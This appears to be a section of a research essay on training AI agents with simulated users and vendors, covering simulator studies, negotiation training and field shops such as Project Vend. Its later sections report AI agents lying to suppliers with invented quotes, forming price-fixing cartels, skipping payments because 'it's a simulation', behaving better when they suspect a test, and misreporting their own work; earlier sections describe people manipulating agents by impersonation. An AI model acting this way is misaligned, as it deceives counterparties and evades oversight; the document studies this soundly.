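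The second fine-tuned simulator provides a limited test of whether training with an older simulator goes stale. Suh and colleagues trained it on later WildChat conversations that don't overlap with the first set and are mostly with the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8 with the second, against 76.8 for the next best assistant, so what it had learned from older conversations was still useful with a simulator of more recent users. But both simulators imitate people on the same website and started from the same language model. Prices and approval rules also change in ways that chat habits don't, so the result is weak evidence about whether a year-old simulated vendor is still useful for training.

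### Personas, larger simulators and real transcripts

Giving the simulator personas added little once the opening messages were real. On WildBench, the persona-trained assistant beat the one trained with real openings alone 51.0% of the time, within the margin of error. It did 2.1 points better with each of the two fine-tuned simulators. This fits what Phan and colleagues, among others, found: prompted models remain too helpful, because an instruction to be impatient changes their tone more easily than it changes what the user asks for next.

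Larger prompted simulators didn't help much either. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona simulator with the newer Qwen3, in 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The resulting assistants beat the untrained one on WildBench 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the original simulator model. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help. Assistants trained with 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, so most of the gain came from the largest. The researchers' explanation is that a larger model told to play a user writes more fluently but not more like a user, while a larger model trained on people's messages imitates them more accurately.

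These simulators were all far weaker than the best commercial models. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that using a leading model wouldn't solve the problem. Across nine unfamiliar simulators, the agent they trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1, while the one they trained with their own simulator, which has only 9 billion parameters, averaged 29.5.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant improved on its untrained version whichever simulator it practised with, including a prompted one. The gain from the prompted simulator may not carry over to people, because Suh and colleagues' basic-trained assistant also beat its untrained version on WildBench but lost that advantage when people judged it.

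A company that has real transcripts could also train on them without a simulator. Suh and colleagues did this by giving the assistant the start of a real conversation and rewarding the single reply it wrote. On WildBench, this assistant beat all those trained with prompted simulators, by 57.3% to 63.0%, and was level with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The test favours it somewhat, because WildBench also uses single replies to real conversations. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher.

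A company with an archive of purchasing emails may gain more from training an agent directly on them than from prompting a model to play the wholesaler. A simulator is most useful if the emails are used to build it. But training on single replies can't teach the agent to do something now that helps later, such as asking about the vendor's stock in the first message in order to propose a cheaper product in the third.

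The experiment also suggests which kinds of realism to check. Simulators whose messages were closer to real ones in meaning and length tended to produce better assistants, but matching people's capitalization or average word length showed no such link. The two types of simulator differed most in when they ended conversations. The fine-tuned simulator usually stopped where the real person had, and the prompted ones almost never did. These patterns are only suggestive because the experiment compared so few simulators. Still, developers should probably first test whether a simulator ends conversations when a real person would, because a simulated vendor that never leaves teaches a buying agent to keep pushing.

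### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem in 2019 with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn points together by delivering soup. Agents that trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with human partners, because they had come to rely on their partner following the same routine as they did.

The researchers recorded people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and used that model as a training partner for a new agent. The agent worked better with real people, even though the imitation was crude. Suh and colleagues present their fine-tuned simulator as the same idea applied to conversation.

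This failure is especially likely in tasks that require cooperation. In a purely competitive game such as chess, a weaker human opponent's mistakes only help an agent that has trained against strong copies of itself. In Overcooked, both players lose points when the partner makes an unexpected move. A purchase involves both competition and cooperation. The buyer and the wholesaler compete over the price, but both lose if the wholesaler takes a routine low offer as an insult and stops replying. A buyer trained only with copies of itself could therefore bargain well against those copies and still lose deals that an ordinary purchasing clerk would have made.

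### Gains in simulated workplaces

Other experiments are more encouraging. UserRL is a set of environments where language models play users who want travel plans or need persuading. In their survey, Li and colleagues report that agents trained in UserRL surpassed commercial models, and that tests with people confirmed the result. Prompted simulators can therefore produce gains that people notice. But UserRL's main comparison was between ways of calculating the reward, so it doesn't show how much more agents would have gained from training with a more realistic simulated user.

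In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a simulated company that sells computer parts. The data company Surge AI built the environment, which has more than 2,500 linked records, such as customers, orders and warranties, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. It reproduces some of the flaws of a real company's systems, such as conflicting dates and searches that return ten results with no sign that there are more. Specialists wrote the tasks and a list of requirements for each. A language model checks the agent's final answer against the list, and the reward is the share of requirements met.

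The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 of these tasks, going through them once. It then met every requirement in 36.76% of 150 new tasks, up from 25.37%. Scores also rose on tests from outside the company:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Calling several software functions at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
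| Retail customer service (τ²-bench) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks in many applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The improvement on Toolathlon is the most surprising, because its tasks, such as marking coursework or managing servers, have little to do with selling computer parts. The agent also became more reliable there, solving 19 of the 108 tasks in all three attempts, up from 10. Mehta and colleagues compared its work before and after training and found it had become better at doing steps in the right order and applying limits such as a 30-day window. These skills are useful in any office, and a simulated finance department could teach them too.

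But none of these tests involved people. Only τ²-bench has a customer who talks back, and a language model plays that customer. Corecraft mostly rewards finding the right records and applying the rules, so training on it doesn't establish whether an agent learns to deal with people. Mehta and colleagues credit the gains to the environment's realism and variety, but they didn't train a second agent in a less realistic version, so ordinary practice with tools might have produced much of the same improvement.

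In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained agents without a working environment. In their method, Simia, a language model reads an example of an agent at work and invents a similar episode from start to finish, including the customer's messages, the agent's actions and the database's replies. The researchers generated 90,000 episodes from about 5,000 examples of airline and retail service, then trained other models to imitate the agent's part. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks rose from 23.8% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning with a simulated environment then raised it to 51.0%.

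Invented episodes were about as useful for training as the same number of episodes from working environments, and on τ²-bench they were more useful. The τ²-bench test, like Corecraft's, used a language model as the customer, this time GPT-4.1 on its most predictable setting. Li, Inan and colleagues did not compare reinforcement learning in simulated and real environments on τ²-bench because even its "real" environment needs a simulated user.

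Calendar and spreadsheet programs can be run for real, so practice with them can be compared with practice on an imitation. A 7-billion-parameter agent practised either with the real programs or with OpenAI's o4-mini imitating them. After practice with the imitation, it completed 64.7% of tasks involving two programs and 34.5% of those involving three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% after practice with the real programs. The differences are small and come from one model. A proposed explanation is that o4-mini gave more informative feedback. When the agent failed to book a meeting, the real software returned a short, fixed error message, while o4-mini explained that the time overlapped with a lunch break.

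An agent can sometimes learn well from an unrealistically helpful partner. A simulated finance department that explained exactly why it rejected an order might teach the agent the purchasing policy faster than a real one would. An unusually accommodating vendor would be less useful, because real vendors don't share a fixed rule for responding to pressure.

### Trained negotiators

Several teams have trained language models to bargain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a typical method. The researchers have language models negotiate with each other, train a model to imitate the good examples, and then improve it through reinforcement learning with a rule-based score. The model can't raise this score by flattering a grader, but it has still learned from how language models bargain.

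The 30-billion-parameter buyer from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that made more deals with unyielding sellers also gained more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.1 on new test cases. It kept its advantage against sellers stronger than those it had trained with. This result, from a form of cross-simulator evaluation, makes it less likely that the buyer had merely learned one model's quirks.

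The change in the buyer's behaviour during training is more worrying. The buyer began with naive bargaining and ended with sophisticated persuasion, which may work only on language models. If all language models give way to the same phrases, tests with unfamiliar models can't reveal this. Success in those tests is therefore weaker evidence that gains will carry over to people for persuasion than for a skill such as keeping to a budget.

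An agent can also fail because its training left out other parts of the market, such as competitors. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine designs of negotiating program in a market with limited demand. A program trained by reinforcement learning on isolated negotiations found far fewer trading partners when rivals competed for the same demand. A version trained with rivals avoided this problem, but failed because some of the numbers it received in the market differed from those in training. Neither problem would have appeared in a test with one buyer and one seller. Similarly, an agent trained as a wholesaler's only customer won't have learned that another company might buy the last 200 chairs while it negotiates for another dollar off.

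To find out whether a trained buyer's skill carries over to people, researchers would have to test it against human sellers. *PieArena* (2026) shows how they could do this. Students on a university course played sellers and negotiated with one of two versions of a language-model buyer, assigned at random. Of the 89 completed sessions, 92.1% ended in a deal. If the two versions were buyers trained with different simulated sellers, the exercise would be a bargaining equivalent of Suh and colleagues' study. The students would respond to persuasion as people do, though having just taken a course in negotiation may make them harder to pressure than the average sales representative.

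### Retraining the simulator as the agent changes

A simulator that imitates people well at the start of training may become less accurate later, because the agent may start doing things that the buyers in the records never did. Suppose those buyers usually mentioned one competing quote, but the agent learns that listing six earns a large discount from the simulated wholesaler. The records don't show how a real wholesaler responds to six quotes, so the discount has no basis in them. Li and colleagues' survey describes the same problem in other simulated environments and calls it hallucination drift.

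Suh and colleagues kept their simulators fixed, but they propose two remedies. The first is to start each simulated conversation at some point in a real one and run it for only a few turns, so errors have less time to build up. But the agent then can't learn tactics that take more turns to work. If the simulated negotiation always stops after two more messages, the agent will never find out whether holding at $95 for five rounds would have worked.

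The second remedy is to let people use the partly trained agent, record how they respond, and retrain the simulator on the new conversations. In the example, a few real wholesalers would receive the message with six quotes, and the next version of the simulator would respond as they did. This addresses the cause of the problem, but it brings back the expense and risk that simulation was meant to avoid. Suh and colleagues suggest collecting data from people occasionally, with long periods of simulated training in between.

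Most experience with updating a simulator during training comes from web browsing. The survey describes WebEvolver, which alternates between improving an agent and improving a model that predicts what the next web page will show. Agents trained this way kept improving after agents trained with a fixed simulator had levelled off. However, a simulated wholesaler is harder to correct than a simulated web page, because developers can reload a real page whenever they need to but can't keep asking a real wholesaler the same question.

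In *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second AI, Claude Opus 5, read the conversations and training records while an agent trained with simulated users, and changed whatever seemed to be going wrong. It could rewrite the user's persona, correct a faulty reward or adjust the training settings without stopping the run. It could also edit a rule-based user, which gave out information only under set conditions, and choose how often this user replaced the one played by a language model.

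On ColBench, where an agent must ask questions to find out what a user wants, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the final tests, and the second AI never saw the results, so it couldn't have adjusted the training to suit those tests. The improvement on τ²-bench was smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%, and one earlier method remained better at the retail tasks.

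It isn't clear how much of this gain came from changing the simulated user. Simply mixing the rule-based user with the language model in equal parts raised success on ColBench from 20.0% to only 21.3%, which is within the margin of error. The rest could have come from better rewards or settings. Cai and colleagues also allowed up to five training runs per experiment and didn't give the other methods the same amount of compute.

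Retraining on new human conversations makes a simulator more like people. The revisions in *EAU* were instead meant to make the agent learn faster, and the second AI had no human replies to compare with the simulated user's. It might make a chair vendor stricter because the agent was winning too easily, which could move the vendor closer to real wholesalers or further away. Cai and colleagues warn that their results shouldn't be taken as evidence of reliable behaviour with real users. To keep a simulated vendor accurate as the agent changes, a company would need real vendors' replies to the agent's latest tactics, and it could get those only by letting an unfinished agent write to them.

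## Field evidence: from simulated shops to real customers and suppliers

Andon Labs found out how people respond to an agent by letting one run a real shop. In early 2025, the company turned its simulated vending business into a real one at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund recall building the first version in about three days, reusing almost all of Vending-Bench's code and replacing the simulated sales with real ones.

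### Phase one: real customers and a pretend wholesaler

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month or so of a shop run by Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

In phase one, Claudius dealt with real customers, but Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius's tool for emailing wholesalers couldn't send real emails. Phase one is therefore evidence about dealing with human customers, but not real suppliers.

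In Vending-Bench, code worked out how much of each product sold, so customers couldn't ask for anything. In the real shop, most of the activity came from people ordering odd items on Slack, although Backlund had expected the agent to study sales figures and adjust its stock. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 for six online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

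Claudius's shop lost money. Anthropic employees quickly found they could talk Claudius into discounts, and sometimes into giving things away. One pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense when employees were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

### Phase two: a manager that usually said yes

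Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful shop run by Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had records of its customers, suppliers and orders, and its stock list always showed what each item had cost. It could compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering, though a person still had to approve every purchase. Anthropic also made it research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Weekly losses became rare, and the business added machines in New York and London.

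Claudius also got a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, which played a role close to that of a simulated finance department. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop revenue too. Anthropic suspects that the shop began making money despite Seymour's management.

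An agent trained with an approver like this could learn to ask for a refund whenever it couldn't get a discount. A stricter persona might not prevent that, since Andon Labs had already told Seymour in strong terms to put profit first. According to Backlund, Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour would make an exception, and after enough messages the two would agree about everything. Petersson guesses that both were returning to the helpful-assistant character, as models did in the experiments on persona drift. Claudius and Seymour also ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, which is a reason not to build a simulated finance department from the same model as the buying agent.

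### Pressure from staff and journalists

Phase two's agents did well with customers who dealt in good faith, but others could still mislead them. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. During a vote on the manager's name, according to Petersson, one person claimed that Apple's chief executive had endorsed a suggestion on behalf of every Apple employee, and Claudius counted 164,000 votes for it. Another person convinced Claudius that the vote was to choose the manager, and briefly became Claudius's manager.

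Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. They manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. They had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit. One customer persuaded an agent to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then to accept some of that credit as payment. Other people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to approve the purchase. At least one of the machines seems to have belonged to Project Vend, since the report mentions the same business name, so the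 report isn't fully independent of that project.

The customers were also unusual. Andon Labs says people tried to trick each deployment several times on most days, which it acknowledges may make the tests less realistic. A typical office-furniture wholesaler wouldn't invent elections to trick a buyer, but it would have more money at stake in misleading one.

### What the shops add to the simulation

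The experiments differed in which side of the business was real.

| | Customers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Code | A language model |
| Project Vend, phase one | Anthropic employees | Andon Labs |
| Project Vend, phase two | Anthropic employees, then journalists | Real sellers, with a person approving purchases |

Some of the failures had already appeared in simulation. One Vending-Bench agent had treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a similar mistake by Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a conference at the request of about 25 *Fortune* journalists. Vendo recorded items as obtained when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. Claudius also had a breakdown similar to that of the Vending-Bench agent that tried to contact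 the FBI. It hallucinated a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Vending-Bench gave much less warning of failures that customers set off, for example by pleading for a discount, claiming a false identity or proposing an illegal contract. Backlund calls people "out of distribution", meaning that they behave in ways the simulation didn't include. Developers can add such situations once they have seen them, and Vending-Bench 2 includes customers who ask for refunds.

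But Project Vend doesn't measure simulator overfitting. Anthropic didn't train a model to be a shopkeeper, in Vending-Bench or anywhere else, so Claudius had no habits from a simulated shop to carry over to the real one. Project Vend also can't show what caused the improvement between its phases, because the models, tools, instructions and customers' behavior all changed. Anthropic says it helped that employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

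The shops are more informative about simulated vendors, because Claudius was a language model playing a vendor and its buyers were people. It was instructed to make a profit but sold below cost to anyone who pushed. A chair wholesaler played by the same model would probably have done so too. Newer models may be firmer, since Vendo refused a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior *Fortune* staff. Backlund says Claudius, too, now sets prices too low less often.

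### Dealing with real suppliers

Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent named Luna hires staff, sets prices and deals with vendors, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna's own blog post, *On Running a Real Business*, mentions vendors who stop replying. An agent wouldn't have learned to handle this in the original Vending-Bench, where wholesalers answered overnight. But the post is weak evidence, because Luna's accounts of the shop can be wrong. When someone asked why the shop was closed on a weekend, Luna said it was giving the team a rest. Backlund told Latent Space that Luna had actually lost track of its scheduling tools, in which it had assigned people to work that weekend.

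Results from these businesses are mixed. Lichtenberg reports that at a *Fortune* conference in June 2026, Petersson doubted that people could do much better than the agent running Anthropic's vending machine, but said that agents do worse in more complicated businesses. Slashdot reports that when a journalist from the news site SFGate visited Andon Market in September 2026, it had no customers and was losing money. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) describes how the agent at Andon Labs' café ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, and bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Real suppliers will usually fill a foolish order without comment, so an agent can't rely on them to catch its mistakes.

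Large companies' purchasing agents deal with many more suppliers, but some of the best-known claims about them come from the companies involved. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites only Pactum's website for its statement about Walmart's use of Pactum's agents. A 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article by Van Hoek and colleagues, including a Walmart manager, reports that in a pilot, Pactum's chatbot reached agreements with 64% of 89 suppliers and saved 1.5% on average. The suppliers were real, but the pilot predates today's language-model agents. Walmart also chose suppliers that its buyers had little time to negotiate with, so the saving shows that automated negotiation can be better than none, but doesn't show that it is better than negotiation by a skilled buyer.

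The independent evidence in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* comes from experiments rather than company deployments. It cites a study by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people playing retailers bargained with suppliers played by language models. The simulated suppliers reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people, but behaved stably only when the researchers told them the minimum profit to accept. For simulated vendors with an explicit limit, this result is more encouraging than those from Project Vend. Another study it cites, by Kirshner and colleagues (2026), found that language models were more inclined to agree than people were.

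Even a careful field study would have trouble separating an agent's skill from the effect of the cost checks and human approvals that companies use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* deliberately left these safeguards out. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. If a company reports good results with a weak model, they may be due mostly to its safeguards.

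### Lies to simulated suppliers

People exploited the agent in Project Vend, whereas agents in later Vending-Bench runs more often tried to exploit others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" when it had no such quote. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had used similar tactics. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 also invented quotes, and that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs.

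A simulation can reward an agent too much for inventing a competitor's quote. A supplier played by a language model can't easily check the quote, and it won't warn other wholesalers about the buyer. A real sales representative may know what competitors charge or may ask to see the quote in writing. If the agent can't produce it, the company may lose the discount and the supplier's trust. An agent trained only with the simulated supplier would learn that a false quote works as well as a real one and is easier to get.

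It is less clear that lying improved the agents' results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception of this kind by Claude Opus 4.8, which paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did. But Opus 4.8 also sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, so its honesty may explain little of its poor performance. Fable 5 lied and still earned less than Opus 4.7. In the competitive runs, GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and beat Opus 5.

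This conduct also varies by model. Petersson said in the interview that recent models from OpenAI and Google almost never behaved this way. Within the Claude family, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

### Would an agent do the same to a real supplier?

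Fable 5 often excused its conduct by noting that it was in a simulation. In one run, it reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs says Fable 5 justified misconduct like this more than any other model the company had tested. Earlier models had noticed the simulation too. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" in its plans, according to the website Claude World.

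If agents lie only to counterparties they believe are unreal, they may never lie to a real wholesaler. Petersson compares such lying to killing a character in *Grand Theft Auto*, which doesn't worry us because players know it's a game. In one test that supports this reading, a model behaved worse when Andon Labs told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. Backlund gave no figures, and the test doesn't show how well the model would behave if it were sure the supplier was real.

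Other evidence suggests that the conduct could carry over. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization". That excuse would work just as well in a real market. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, apparently because the simulation might penalise it. An agent with that motive might lie to a real supplier when it expected no penalty. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, which led the company to speculate that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect the misconduct. A sales representative would often find it hard to tell that a rival's quote was false.

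The first reading is reassuring only if agents can also tell real counterparties from simulated ones. An office vending machine at least has customers who can complain about an empty shelf, but a purchase of office chairs may happen entirely by email, and emails look much the same whether a person or a model writes them. Backlund points out that developers train models in many simulations and often tell them that the situation is real. A model could therefore mistake a real wholesaler for another simulated one. Vending Times (2026) reports that Petersson considers it unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment.

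Agents sometimes lie to real people too. In the August 2025 safety report, an agent based on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it used a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. The tool didn't exist, but the agent made up its name and settings when the employee asked. Another agent invented four members of a pricing team. These older agents mostly lied to please people rather than to make money, so their behavior is evidence that agents will deceive real people, but not that they will cheat suppliers for profit.

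Instructions also affect how agents behave. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, the prompt threatened to shut down all but the most profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company's safety tests. Petersson says that the misconduct stopped when the prompt told models that only their ethics counted, and that prompts between these extremes produced intermediate results. A company could forbid its buying agent to make false claims and use code to block any message that mentions a competitor's price unless the agent has the quote on file. These measures would protect real suppliers whichever interpretation is right.

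An agent that suspects it is in a simulation can also look better than it is. If it stays honest with a simulated wholesaler because it suspects a test, as Opus 4.8 sometimes did when it expected a penalty, its honesty there is weak evidence of how it will treat a real wholesaler. More realistic simulated vendors would help with this too, because they would give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested.
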